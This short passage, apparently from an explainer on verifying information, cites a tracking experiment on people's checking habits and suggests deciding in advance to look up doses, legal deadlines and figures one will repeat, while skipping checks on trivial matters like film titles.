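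Most people in the tracking experiment either looked further every time or never did, so changing a habit may be easier than judging whether to check each answer. Someone could decide in advance to look up any dose, any legal deadline and any figure they plan to repeat to others, however familiar it seems, and not to check film titles unless they are about to buy the disc.
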